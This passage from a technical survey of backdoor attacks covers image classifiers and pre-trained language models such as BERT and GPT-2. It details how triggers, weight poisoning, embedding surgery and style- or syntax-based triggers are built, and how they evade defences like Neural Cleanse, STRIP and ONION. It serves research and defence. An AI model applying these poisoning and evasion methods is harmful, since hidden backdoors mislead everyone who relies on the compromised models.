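$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i}p_{n,i}\log_2 p_{n,i}$$

A low score means the network stays confident no matter what the system mixes into the image. The defender sets the threshold using only clean images, by choosing what share of them the system may wrongly reject.

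With its threshold set to reject 1% of clean images, STRIP missed none of the 2,000 triggered images in each of its tests on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. On handwritten digits, it missed none with a heart-shaped trigger but 1.85% with a small square, so the miss rate of less than 1% given in the abstract holds overall but not for every trigger. STRIP also caught a faint Hello Kitty picture spread over the whole image, the kind of large trigger that can defeat Neural Cleanse. Ten blends were enough for traffic signs and added about 6 milliseconds to a prediction that normally took under 5.

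Gao and colleagues limited their claims for STRIP to triggers that work on any image. They built a backdoor that worked on seven of CIFAR-10's classes and only weakly on others. They concluded that STRIP would probably miss it unless the defender already had some triggered images to study.

### Varying the pattern and position

Using the same trigger every time can be a problem for the attacker even if no defender is searching for it. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) call a trigger static if it has the same appearance and position in training and in use. They found that backdoors with static triggers weaken when the trigger's appearance or position changes at test time, and explored how a defender could exploit this. A defender who intercepts a single image with a static trigger may also be able to cut out the patch and train the network to ignore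 it.

In *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020) trained networks to respond to many different small squares in several positions. In the simplest version, each square is random noise. In two others, a second neural network generates the squares, and the most advanced version lets the attacker generate a square for any chosen class. The attack success rate was about 100% on handwritten digits, celebrity faces and CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was around 92%, compared with 92.4% for a clean network.

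Neural Cleanse classified all of these networks as clean. Salem and colleagues give two explanations, that the trigger varied and that the networks had a backdoor for every class. Wang and colleagues had already shown that many infected classes defeat the outlier test in Neural Cleanse, so the result does not prove that the varying trigger fooled it.

The result against STRIP is also narrower than the abstract suggests. The test covered only the most advanced version of the attack, with the patterns at half strength so that blending would disrupt them more easily. Scores for triggered and clean images then overlapped for some target classes but not all. An attacker could still keep trying new squares until one evaded detection.

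A detector called MNTD did better at first. It is a classifier trained on clean and backdoored networks to tell the two apart, so it does not have to reconstruct a trigger. Salem and colleagues trained 50 such detectors, and between 74% and 98% of them recognized the dynamic backdoors, depending on the version. The figure fell to 2% only after they trained the most advanced attack specifically to fool this kind of detector.

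### A different trigger for each image

In Salem and colleagues' attack, any of the squares still works on any image. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) made each trigger work only on the image it was generated for. A generator network takes an image and produces a pattern for it. The attacker trains the classifier to give the target answer when an image carries its own pattern, and the correct answer when the pattern was generated for a different image.

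| Dataset | Clean accuracy | ASR with own trigger | Accuracy with another image's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.54% | 99.54% | 95.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.65% | 99.32% | 88.16% |
| German traffic signs | 99.27% | 99.84% | 96.80% |

This removes what both defences rely on. Neural Cleanse finds no small pattern that works on every image, because none exists. When STRIP blends in another picture, the image no longer matches its trigger, so the backdoor switches off and the predictions vary as they would for a clean image. Fine-pruning did not help either, because removing dormant neurons never brought the attack's success rate substantially below clean accuracy.

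Varying the trigger's appearance between images was not enough to evade Neural Cleanse. Nguyen and Tran trained a CIFAR-10 network without requiring that a trigger made for one image fail on others. The generator could still produce different patterns for different images, but a pattern made for one image now worked on others, and Neural Cleanse easily detected the backdoor, with an anomaly index of 9.43.

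The patterns themselves were not subtle. Nguyen and Tran called them unnatural and left making them less visible to later work.

### WaNet: warping instead of a patch

The same two researchers took up that problem a few months later in *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021). Their trigger is a slight, smooth warp, as if the image were printed on rubber and stretched a little in places, with nothing added to it. They argue that people are good at noticing out-of-place objects but bad at noticing small geometric changes, while neural networks can detect both.

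In WaNet, the attacker uses one fixed warp for all images, but its effect on the pixels depends on what is in each picture. For this reason, *DeBackdoor* (2025), a paper on detecting backdoors, classes WaNet as a dynamic attack.

The attack success rate was between 98.78% and 99.86% on four datasets, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.15%. In a first version, the networks learned tiny pixel-level traces of the warping process instead of the warp itself, and Neural Cleanse could expose these traces. Nguyen and Tran solved this by also training on images with other, random warps and correct labels. They report that no existing defence could then recognize or remove the backdoor.

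They also asked people to tell triggered images from clean ones, and compared WaNet with four earlier kinds of trigger. These are the shares of images that people judged wrongly:

| Trigger | Triggered images | Clean images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| Blended picture | 1.4% | 10.1% | 5.7% |
| Faint stripes | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Fake reflection | 2.3% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
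| WaNet | 38.6% | 17.4% | 28.0% |

WaNet was far harder to spot than the others, but the paper's title overstates this by calling the attack "imperceptible." People recognized 61% of the warped images, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. They were looking for something wrong, which users of a real system rarely do.

### What the attackers had to control

| Attack | What differs between images | Control assumed | Neural Cleanse | STRIP |
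|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salem and colleagues | Pattern and position of a square | Training run, or data only in simpler variants | Evaded, with every class backdoored | Evaded for some target classes |
| Nguyen and Tran, input-aware | A pattern computed for each image | Whole training run | Evaded | Evaded |
| Nguyen and Tran, WaNet | Pixel changes caused by one fixed warp | Whole training run | Evaded after extra training | Evaded, according to the paper |

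The two attacks by Nguyen and Tran evaded the defences best, but they assume the most powerful attacker, one who runs the training and delivers the finished network. Both papers exclude defences that inspect training data, such as spectral signatures, because the customer never sees that data. This is reasonable for someone who downloads a finished network. It hardly applies when the attacker can only add images to somebody else's dataset, where WaNet's poisoned images would still carry false labels that an inspector could find.

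The clean-label attacks hide the poisoning from whoever assembles the dataset, but the patch can be in plain view when the attacker later uses it. Saha and colleagues argue that a trigger's ease of use matters more at that point than its visibility. A sticker is easy to carry, whereas the input-aware attack has to compute a new pattern for every image and spread it across the picture. Salem and colleagues make a similar case for their squares, which an attacker could print in advance.

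They also tested their attack without control of training. The version with random squares needs only poisoned data, and for the other versions the attacker can prepare the generator beforehand on unrelated images. The ASR on handwritten digits was still 100%, but the attacker had to poison about 10% of the training data. The 2017 face-recognition attack, which used a static pair of glasses as the trigger, had needed less than 0.01%.

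## Trigger words and poisoned pre-trained language models, 2019–2021

Image attackers could fade a trigger into a picture or bend the picture slightly. Neither method works on text, because words are discrete. *BadNL* (Chen, Salem and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of adding 0.5 to the word "movie", an operation with no meaning. Even one extra letter, such as the "k" that turns "not" into "knot", may reverse the meaning of a sentence. Text also has no equivalent of the dark corner where Gu and colleagues put their bright pixel, since it is seldom clear which part of a sentence matters least.

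Text triggers are easier for an attacker to deliver than physical ones because they reach the model exactly as typed, without the changes in camera angle that made the results with real glasses so uneven.

### The first text triggers

In *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, Dai, Chen and Li used a whole sentence as the trigger. The sentence was a neutral remark about having watched a film, so it fitted into almost any film review. They inserted it at random places in negative training reviews, sometimes in the middle of another sentence, and relabelled those reviews as positive. The network learned to respond to the trigger wherever it appeared, so the attacker could later place it where it read naturally.

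With 100 poisoned reviews and 10,000 ordinary ones, a poisoning rate of 1%, the ASR was 82.0% for a five-word trigger sentence, 90.3% for ten words and 95.5% for fifteen, so the abstract's figure of "around 95%" holds at this rate only for the longest trigger. Accuracy on clean reviews was 84.0% to 84.4%, compared with 84.5% for a clean network. At 0.5% poisoning, the ASR ranged from 57.5% to 78.4%, and at 2% it was above 96% for every length. The network learned longer sentences more easily from few examples, though a very similar trigger sentence later proved prone to false alarms.

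*Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (2020) describes a defence that looks for suspicious keywords by tracking changes in the network's internal neurons, then removes the training examples that contain those keywords. Like activation clustering for images, it needs no trusted data.

Chen, Salem and colleagues compared triggers made from characters, words and sentences, and looked for versions that preserve the meaning of the text. One version, similar to a faint image trigger, uses control characters that a computer stores but does not display, so a reader sees an ordinary word while the model receives one that is not in its vocabulary. This trigger had an ASR of at least 99.3% on three sets of reviews when placed at the end of the text, and crowd workers rated it best at preserving meaning. However, software that strips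 out such characters would presumably remove it.

In these main experiments, half of the training examples were poisoned, far more than an attacker could secretly add to someone else's data. Chen, Salem and colleagues tested lower rates on a set of short film reviews, using a classifier built on BERT. Fixed triggers needed a poisoning rate of only 2% to exceed an ASR of 90%, while three of the versions designed to preserve meaning needed between 3% and 6%.

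Their results also show that natural wording can weaken a trigger. When they used a language model to pick trigger words that fit the context, the ASR fell to 50.3%, presumably because the words had too little in common for the classifier to learn. They also tried changing a sentence's tense as the trigger, and a rare tense worked almost every time. On long film reviews, the much more common present perfect lowered both the ASR and the clean accuracy by about 10 points, because 44% of the clean reviews already contained it. Only 5.3% of the short reviews did, and there the ASR dropped by half a point.

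The same triggers worked on a system translating English into German, where the attack aimed to add a chosen phrase to the translation. Once the poisoning rate passed 0.6%, three of the four trigger types tested had an ASR above 90%, with little effect on translation quality. A rate of 0.6% is roughly 27,000 of the 4.6 million sentence pairs in the dataset.

### Trigger words inside generated sentences

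Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit*, hid trigger words in a new sentence that a text generator wrote to fit the surrounding passage. Their attack, TrojanLM, can require two words to appear together, so the attacker can use common words without ordinary text constantly setting off the backdoor.

When the poisoned examples always contained both trigger words, either word alone often activated the backdoor, even though the attack was meant to require both. In the worst case, a toxic-comment filter built on XLNet, another pre-trained transformer, correctly classified only 20% of comments containing a single trigger word. Training on correctly labelled examples with just one of the words raised this to 98%.

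TrojanLM's attacker releases a pre-trained model, knows what task the user has in mind, and has a small sample of data for it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested three tasks:

- In toxic comment detection, the ASR was between 86% and 99%, and performance on clean comments barely changed.
- In question answering, the aim was to make the system take its answer from the inserted sentence. This worked 79% to 97% of the time.
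- In text completion, the aim was to make GPT-2, an early text-writing model from OpenAI, produce toxic language. The ASR was 94% to 97% if the user left the model's own weights alone, and 74% to 80% if the user fine-tuned all of them.

Crowd workers rated the generated sentences slightly more fluent than real ones, at 3.84 out of 5 against 3.77, but not all of them made sense. One, inserted into a passage about the Super Bowl, quotes a football executive as waiting to "see the potato in the uniform". The insertions also led people to change their answers in 16% of toxicity judgements and 21% of reading questions, although the paper puts both figures below 20%. In some of the attack's successes, the inserted sentence may therefore have changed the correct answer.

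| Attack and system | Poisoning rate | ASR | Performance on clean text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence, LSTM review classifier | 1% | 82.0–95.5% | 84.0–84.4% accuracy, against 84.5% for a clean network |
| BadNL character trigger, BERT review classifier | 3% | 98.9% | Accuracy 1.5 points above a clean model |
| TrojanLM, GPT-2 text completion, fully fine-tuned | 2.5% | 73.7–79.8% | Perplexity 9.81–9.84, against 9.75 for a clean model |

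Chen, Salem and colleagues had written that defences such as Neural Cleanse and STRIP cannot be applied directly to text, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues adapted both. Their version of STRIP mixes the words of two texts instead of blending two images. On a toxicity filter built on BERT, with the threshold set to reject 5% of clean comments, it caught between 66% and 95% of inputs whose trigger words had been scattered at random. It caught between 5.5% and 71% of inputs containing TrojanLM's sentences, depending on the kind of trigger. The pattern was less clear on XLNet, where STRIP sometimes caught TrojanLM's sentences more often than the scattered words.

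The text version of Neural Cleanse searches for an embedding that changes the label of every comment, then checks which real words lie closest to it. When the trigger was a noun and a verb, a trigger word was among the ten closest in 75% of the tests with scattered words but only 19% of those with TrojanLM.

### Backdoors meant to survive fine-tuning

By 2020, a developer who wanted a text classifier would usually download BERT or a similar model and fine-tune it. An attacker who poisons the pre-trained weights can therefore affect everyone who builds on them, even if their own data are clean, whereas poisoned reviews affect only the models trained on them. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) suggest in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* that an attacker could get such weights to users by pretending to host a copy of a standard model or by offering one that is supposedly specialized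 for a certain field.

People who fine-tune BERT normally update all its weights, whereas the user in the Swedish road-sign test retrained only the later layers. Kurita and colleagues wanted their backdoor to still produce a chosen label after this fine-tuning. Their attacker knows the user's task but not the training settings. In some tests the attacker also has the user's dataset, which is realistic when the data are public. In others, the attacker has only a dataset for a similar task.

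Fine-tuning can erase a backdoor even though the user does not know it is there. Let $L_P$ measure how badly the model performs the backdoor, and $L_{FT}$ how badly it performs the user's task. After one small step of fine-tuning, the backdoor's score changes by approximately:

$$\Delta L_P \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_P \cdot \nabla L_{FT}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Each gradient $\nabla$ is the direction in which changing the weights worsens the corresponding score fastest. If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their product is negative and $L_P$ rises, so improving the user's task damages the backdoor. Over many steps, the model may lose the backdoor entirely, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

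Kurita and colleagues' first remedy, RIPPLe, adds a penalty to the attacker's training whenever the weight changes that teach the backdoor conflict with those the user's fine-tuning would make. The penalty pushes the model towards weights from which fine-tuning should weaken the backdoor less. An attacker without the user's data estimates the conflict from similar data.

The other remedy relies on the trigger words being rare, because fine-tuning hardly changes the embedding of a word that almost never appears in the user's data. Before poisoning the model, the attacker replaces the trigger words' embeddings with the average embedding of words that already suggest the target class, such as "great" for positive reviews. Kurita and colleagues call this replacement embedding surgery, and they call the two remedies together RIPPLES.

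The experiments covered sentiment classification, toxic comment detection and spam detection. The triggers were meaningless combinations of letters, with one inserted in each short film review, three in each comment and thirty in each email. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after the user fine-tuned BERT on clean data. Ranges cover results on several similar datasets.

| Task and attacker's data | Ordinary poisoning | RIPPLe | RIPPLES |
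|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, user's dataset | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sentiment, similar datasets | 14.5–100% | 99.8–100% | 100% |
| Toxic comments, user's dataset | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Toxic comments, similar datasets | 74.2–79.5% | 80.4–87.1% | 96.7–100% |
| Spam, user's dataset | 97.1% | 0.4% | 57.8% |
| Spam, similar dataset | 97.3% | 24.5% | 60.5% |

When the attacker had the user's dataset, ordinary poisoning was enough for sentiment and toxic-comment classification. The remedies helped more when the attacker had only similar data, though ordinary poisoning still reached a 100% success rate with two of the three similar sentiment datasets. RIPPLES left sentiment accuracy at 92.2% to 92.4%, compared with 92.9% for a clean model.

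Ordinary poisoning got the most spam through, but it cut the filter's F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, from 99.0 to 41.0. Nobody would have deployed a filter that poor. With the similar dataset, RIPPLES reached an F1 score of only 68.8, which a user would also notice. RIPPLES both kept the filter working, at 98.8, and got a majority of spam through only when it used the user's own data. Kurita and colleagues suggest that spam is hard to disguise because it repeats many obvious clues, such as get-rich-quick schemes.

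The user's training settings strongly affected the attack's success. With a higher learning rate and smaller batches, the ASR for sentiment under RIPPLES fell to 63.1% when the attacker had the user's dataset and 50.0% to 55.8% when the attacker had similar ones. A clean model scored 6.3%. The penalty alone was sometimes less effective than ordinary poisoning, and embedding surgery alone reached only 30% to 39%, so the attack needed both. These settings also lowered the clean model's accuracy from 92.9% to 90.9%. Kurita and colleagues suggest fine-tuning at a learning rate just below the point where training breaks down, but for sentiment this protection is incomplete and lowers accuracy somewhat.

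They also used the names of five technology companies as triggers. The backdoored model labelled every negative review containing one of the names as positive, and its accuracy on clean inputs was 92%. An attacker who plants this kind of backdoor doesn't have to tamper with any input, because people writing about the company would supply the trigger.

### Checking every word

Kurita and colleagues recommend checking a downloaded file's hash, but since that does not help against a dishonest publisher, they also propose a test of the weights. The user inserts every word in the vocabulary, one at a time, into sample texts and measures how often it changes the label to a given class. When this rate is plotted against word frequency, a trigger should stand out as a rare word with an unusually strong effect. The test worked for the sentiment and toxicity models, but the results were less clear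 for spam, where the triggers were weaker. Kurita and colleagues expected that triggers made of several words would require a better test.

### Changing a single word embedding

An attacker can plant a backdoor without retraining the model. In *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) changed only the embedding of one rare word, which is 768 of the about 110 million numbers in the version of BERT they used. They searched for an embedding that would make the model assign any text containing the word to the target class, and kept its length the same as the original's so that it would not stand out.

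Since nothing else in the model changes, its output is exactly the same for every text without the trigger. This also solves a problem for an attacker with no data from the user's task. Retraining a whole classifier on unrelated text tends to ruin it, but an attacker who adjusts one embedding can use almost any text. Yang, Li and colleagues inserted the trigger into passages from Wikipedia and attacked classifiers that had already been fine-tuned for sentiment:

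| Classifier attacked using Wikipedia text | ASR, whole model retrained | Clean accuracy | ASR, one embedding changed | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 81.5% | 62.4% | 100% | 92.6% |
| Long film reviews | 98.9% | 50.1% | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Amazon reviews | 22.0% | 89.3% | 99.9% | 97.0% |

The embedding attack was weaker when the attacker prepared it on texts much shorter than the user's. When prepared on film reviews of about ten words, it had an ASR of 73.1% against the Amazon classifier, whose reviews averaged nearly 80 words. Preparing it on longer passages from Wikipedia fixed the problem.

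In a separate test, the user fine-tuned the altered model on clean reviews. The ASR was still at least 98.3% in all four combinations of datasets. In the hardest one, the attacker had only short film reviews and the user fine-tuned on long ones. Ordinary poisoning had an ASR of 34.6%, RIPPLES 98.2% and the single embedding 98.3%. The RIPPLES model's accuracy was 88.6%, compared with 93.7% for the model with the altered embedding. The backdoor probably lasted because fine-tuning seldom changes a rare word's embedding, as Kurita and colleagues had explained. The attacker always had either the user's dataset or other film reviews, so the test does not show that a backdoor prepared from Wikipedia alone would last as well.

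A backdoor contained entirely in one word is easy to find. Yang, Li and colleagues recommend inserting each rare word into a few clean texts, much as Kurita and colleagues had suggested. Only a trigger should make the model put all of those texts in the same class.

### Moving the backdoor into the lower layers

Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, tried to make backdoors survive fine-tuning. Ordinary poisoning computes its loss only from the last layer's output, so it mostly changes the upper layers, which fine-tuning also changes most. Their method computes a loss at every layer, so the lower layers, closest to the input, also learn to respond to the trigger.

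In a fine-tuned model, the lower layers still reacted to the trigger, and that reaction faded only in the layers near the top. In a model poisoned with RIPPLe, by contrast, the lower layers hardly distinguished the trigger from another rare word.

All the methods worked at an ordinary learning rate. At a much higher one, the ASR on short film reviews was 12.0% for ordinary poisoning, 18.0% for RIPPLe and 56.5% for layerwise poisoning. A clean model scored 8.9%, so about 48 points of the layerwise result came from the backdoor. Layerwise poisoning also lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 89.5%. The comparison somewhat favors it, because Li, Song and colleagues tested RIPPLe without embedding surgery, and RIPPLe had also done worse without that step in Kurita and colleagues' tests. BadEdit, which edits weights directly, later used layerwise poisoning as a baseline.

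Long texts weakened the attack. When the attacker prepared the model on short film reviews and the user fine-tuned it on long ones, a single trigger gave an ASR of only 15.0%, compared with 8.6% for a clean model. Inserting ten triggers in each review raised the ASR to 55.7%, but ten strange words are much easier to notice than one.

Li, Song and colleagues also addressed the vocabulary check by using a pair of rare tokens as the trigger and training the model to ignore either one alone. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, which make roughly 450 million pairs, so testing every pair would take far longer than testing every token. On short reviews, the pair had an ASR of 54.5%, slightly below the single token's 56.5%. The pair did better in spam detection, with an ASR of 72.4% against the single token's 48.4% when the attacker had the user's emails. Li, Song and colleagues suspect that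 learning to connect the two tokens makes the backdoor harder to erase.

### Backdoors for tasks the attacker cannot predict

In all these attacks on pre-trained weights, the attacker had to guess what the user would do with the model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tried to loosen this requirement by preparing one TrojanLM model for two possible tasks. Its ASR was above 92% in question answering and ranged from 43.5% to 97.3% in toxic comment detection, depending on the trigger and the target label. Each added task also increased the computation needed for training.

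Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, described NeuBA, an attack that uses no labels. A pre-trained model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the user adds a small classifier that turns this list into a label. NeuBA makes the model produce a fixed list whenever a certain trigger appears, whatever the rest of the text contains. The user's classifier then gives every text with that trigger the same label, as long as fine-tuning leaves the fixed list roughly unchanged.

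The attacker does not know which label this will be. NeuBA therefore uses six triggers and ties them to lists that are far apart, in the hope that each of the user's labels will have at least one trigger. After fine-tuning on sentiment, toxic comments and spam, the ASR for each label ranged from 91.9% to 100% with BERT, and from 96.7% to 100% with RoBERTa, a later version of BERT. On clean inputs, the backdoored models scored within half a point of models without the backdoor. The same method gave an ASR of 100% on three image tasks with two image networks.

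These are best-case figures, because Zhang, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned each model five times and reported the best result for each label. The user's classifier starts from random values, so the same trigger can produce different labels in different runs. In any one system, all six triggers might produce the same label. If a task had more than six classes, the six triggers could not cover them all.

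The attacker must also find out what each trigger does. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022), a paper on defences, explains that after the user has fine-tuned the model, the attacker searches the planted triggers for one that gives the wanted label. This search requires access to the finished system, and the trial inputs might give the attacker away.

*BadPre* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2021) was one of two more attacks of this kind to appear in late 2021. Chen, Meng and colleagues call it the first backdoor attack on pre-trained language models that does not depend on the task, although NeuBA had appeared nine months earlier. BERT learns by filling in missing words. BadPre trains it to fill in random words when the trigger is present, and models fine-tuned from it inherit the fault. *UOR* (2023), which introduces another attack, points out that BadPre mainly worsens the model's performance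 instead of producing a particular label. That might be enough to get a message past a filter, but it gives the attacker less control.

The other attack came from Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*. According to *UOR*, it ties trigger words to outputs chosen in advance, as NeuBA does, but defines those outputs differently. It also relies on several outputs to cover the labels of an unknown task, so the attacker still cannot pick a label before the user trains the classifier.

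Zhang, Xiao and colleagues tried several defences against NeuBA, including resetting some of the weights, training a new model to imitate the poisoned one, and pruning. Pruning, which had also worked against early image backdoors, was the most promising.

Several attacks, including RIPPLES and the single-embedding attack, used rare words as triggers so that fine-tuning would be less likely to overwrite the connection between the trigger and the attacker's chosen behavior. But defenders can also look for rare words, either by checking a model's vocabulary or by filtering its inputs with ONION, which removes out-of-place words.

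## Text triggers that read as ordinary language, 2020–2022

By late 2020, most text backdoors relied on a trigger that did not belong in the sentence around it. *ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defends against these attacks by deleting words that look out of place before the text reaches the classifier. It needs no training data, so people who have downloaded a finished model can also use it.

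ONION measures how well a word fits with GPT-2 and perplexity. It takes the perplexity $p_0$ of the whole text, deletes one word at a time, and takes the perplexity $p_i$ of what is left. The word's suspicion score is the difference:

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

Suppose the invented sentence "The soup was violin warm and the waiter was kind" has a perplexity of 400. Removing "violin" lowers the perplexity to 60, so "violin" scores 340. Removing "kind" leaves the sentence unfinished and raises the perplexity to 450, so "kind" scores −50. With a threshold of 100, ONION deletes only "violin". The defender uses clean texts to choose the lowest threshold that doesn't hurt accuracy much.

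Yang and colleagues later proved why this works for a simple language model that uses only neighbouring pairs of words. They derived an upper limit on the perplexity after a word is deleted. The limit is lower when the deleted word is rare and the words on either side of it often occur together, as when a strange word has been inserted into a common phrase.

Across five attacks that insert words or sentences, ONION lowered the attack success rate by 56 percentage points on average and clean accuracy by about one point. With a rare-word trigger and a BERT classifier of short film reviews, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 40.3%. In a sample of 912 triggered reviews, ONION deleted the trigger from 690, and the attack then worked 18% of the time. The attack worked on all 222 reviews where ONION missed the trigger, and these made up most of the remaining successes.

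No threshold perfectly separates triggers from ordinary words. In one clean review the word "soccer" scored 86.90, while a trigger in another review scored 86.88. A defender can catch more triggers by accepting more damage to ordinary text. Against RIPPLES on film reviews, ONION lowered the ASR from 100% to 62.3% with a 0.8-point loss of accuracy, or to 16.9% with a 3.3-point loss. ONION results from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the accuracy loss is similar.

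Long texts are also difficult for ONION because it has to run GPT-2 once for every word. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) reports that ONION took an average of 1.52 seconds per text and could not stop the attacks on long film reviews.

Fanchao Qi, Zhiyuan Liu and Maosong Sun, who helped write the ONION paper, also helped develop three attacks in 2021 whose triggers contain no odd word for ONION to delete. The ONION paper acknowledges that the method would work poorly against them.

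### Sentence structure

Qi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Killer*, used sentence structure as the trigger. A paraphrasing model rewrites a sentence so that it opens with a subordinate clause. In one example, a remark that there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer becomes "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure." The attacker rewrites some of the training examples this way and gives them the target label. After training, the attacker uses the same kind of paraphrase on any text they want the classifier to mislabel.

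The sentence structure used as a trigger should be rare in the training data. The chosen structure appeared in 0.01% of the film reviews and gave an ASR of 96.9% on validation data. The most common structure, found in 32% of the reviews, gave an ASR of 88.9%. Clean accuracy was also almost 4 points lower with the common structure, because so many ordinary reviews contained the trigger.

On BERT classifiers for sentiment, offensive language and news topics, the ASR was 98.2% to 99.9%. It was still 97.7% to 98.9% with the ONION defense, and 91.5% to 99.5% after fine-tuning on clean data.

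Qi and colleagues tested whether people could spot the rewritten sentences by mixing 40 of them with 160 ordinary ones and asking annotators which ones a machine had altered. The annotators' F1 score was 9.9 out of 100, compared with 72.5 when the trigger was inserted words and 86.8 when it was an inserted sentence. Picking a fifth of the sentences at random would score about 20, so the annotators did no better than guessing at finding the rewritten sentences.

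However, they judged one sentence at a time. The attack poisoned 20% of the training examples, or 30% if the user was going to fine-tune the model afterwards. Anyone who counted sentence structures across the whole dataset would find that one had grown from almost nothing to about a fifth of the examples. The 2019 attack with a fixed sentence worked with 1% of the data poisoned, so this trigger, though harder to see in a single text, is much more conspicuous in the training set.

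BERT learned the structure better than an older LSTM-type network. A small classifier trained on each network's internal representation to recognize rewritten reviews was right 96.6% of the time with BERT and 78.4% with the older network. The researchers suggest that more capable models may be more vulnerable because they learn subtle features more easily.

### Word choice

In *Turn the Combination Lock* (2021), Qi, Yao and colleagues spread the trigger over many word substitutions. A second network, the trigger inserter, replaces words throughout a text with synonyms. It trains alongside the classifier and learns which combinations of synonyms the classifier responds to most reliably. The same word can get different replacements in different sentences, so defenders have no fixed trigger word to search for.

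With this training, the substitutions gave an ASR of 97.1% to 99.6% on the standard version of BERT, compared with 53.9% to 68.4% when the attack always used the rarest available synonym. Both attacks poisoned 10% of the training examples. ONION lowered the ASR of the learned attack to between 92.6% and 95.3%. The learned attack is weaker on texts with few replaceable words, although it still worked more than 75% of the time with a few substitutions.

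Annotators caught 92% of the texts with inserted rare words and 38% of those with substituted words. They found the restructured sentences even harder to judge.

The joint training requires the attacker to run the training and deliver the classifier. This is a stronger threat model than data poisoning, even though the poisoned texts look like something an outsider could contribute.

### Writing style

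Style is more abstract still, since it covers both vocabulary and grammar. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, used a model that rewrites text in the style of Shakespeare, tweets, the Bible, romantic poetry or song lyrics. In their first test, the classifier could most easily tell the Bible style from the original text. On film reviews, the Bible style gave an ASR of 94.7%, while tweets, the least distinctive style, gave 72.3%.

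They also changed the training objective, so that the classifier had to recognize poisoned examples as well as label them. This raised the ASR on film reviews from 92.2% to 94.7%. An attacker who can only contribute data couldn't change the objective, but their attack would be only slightly less successful.

With BERT, the attack success rate (ASR) on the three tasks ranged from 90.7% to 97.6% without the ONION defense and from 89.2% to 97.3% with it. Clean accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.1 points, more than with inserted words. The researchers tuned the poisoning rate for each attack to get the highest ASR while losing less than 3 points of accuracy on validation data.

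The table compares the three attacks on BERT classifiers of short film reviews. The F1 scores measure how well people found the altered texts. The scores for the word-choice attack come from the offensive-language data.

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | ASR | ASR with ONION | People's F1 | People's F1 for rare words, same study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | 20% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 9.9 | 72.5 |
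| Word choice | 10% | 97.2% | 92.9% | 43.7 | 74.8 |
| Biblical style | Tuned | 94.7% | 94.6% | 15.1 | 85.4 |

In 2022, Pan, Zhang and colleagues presented another style attack, LISM, which also uses style transfer models to write the triggered text. They call it the first hidden-trigger attack on language models to use linguistic style, although *Mind the Style of Text!* had appeared the previous year. Both groups argue that inserted words distort a sentence and leave traces that defences can remove.

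### Look-alike characters and generated sentences

*Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) described two triggers that readers are unlikely to notice. One replaces letters with near-identical characters from other alphabets, so the model receives unfamiliar tokens while a reader sees the usual word. Software that converts such characters to a standard form would presumably undo this, just as it could remove the invisible control characters in *BadNL*.

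The other trigger is a fluent sentence that a language model writes for each input. The wording changes every time, and the classifier learns to recognize subtle differences between machine-written and human text. This is the textual counterpart of a dynamic image trigger.

Poisoning 3% of the training data gave an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 97% in toxic comment detection. In question answering, further training on 27 poisoned examples gave an ASR of 91% against a model already trained on about 92,000 examples. These attacks needed far less poisoned data than those based on sentence structure or synonyms.

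### Triggers that ordinary users set off

A drawback of natural-sounding triggers for the attacker is that other people may write something similar. Yang and colleagues found that some fragments of the sentence about seeing a film with friends could set off the backdoor, and they looked for the cause in BERT's attention. The backdoored model's final layer attended to nearly all the words of the trigger sentence and to little else. When only part of the sentence was present, that part still received a large share of the attention.

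They proposed two measures, one for each group of people who might notice something wrong. The detection success rate measures how often whoever runs the system could find the trigger. The tester deletes each word in turn and flags the 10% of words whose removal gives the lowest perplexity. Detection succeeds if the trigger word is flagged. If the trigger is a sentence, more than half of its words must be flagged, because the remaining words could otherwise still activate the backdoor.

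The false trigger rate concerns users. In the main experiments the researchers averaged it over five plausible fragments of each trigger sentence.

| Dataset | Rare word: detected | Full sentence: detected | Full sentence: false triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 99.96% | 0.04% | 63.85% |
| Amazon reviews | 99.48% | 0.02% | 55.23% |
| Yelp reviews | 98.28% | 0.01% | 72.02% |
| Toxic tweets | 69.60% | 0.00% | 88.00% |
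| Toxic comments | 70.36% | 1.16% | 99.23% |

Rare words were harder to detect in toxic posts because those posts already contain unusual insults. Both kinds of trigger had an ASR of at least 95%, but neither did well on both measures.

ONION can weaken sentence triggers despite its near-zero detection rates for them. In *Hidden Killer*, it lowered the ASR of a fixed sentence on BERT by 18.7 points for film reviews and 63.4 points for news. How well a sentence hides depends on the text the attacker inserts it into. The film trigger was a remark about watching a film, while the news trigger was a proverb unrelated to the articles.

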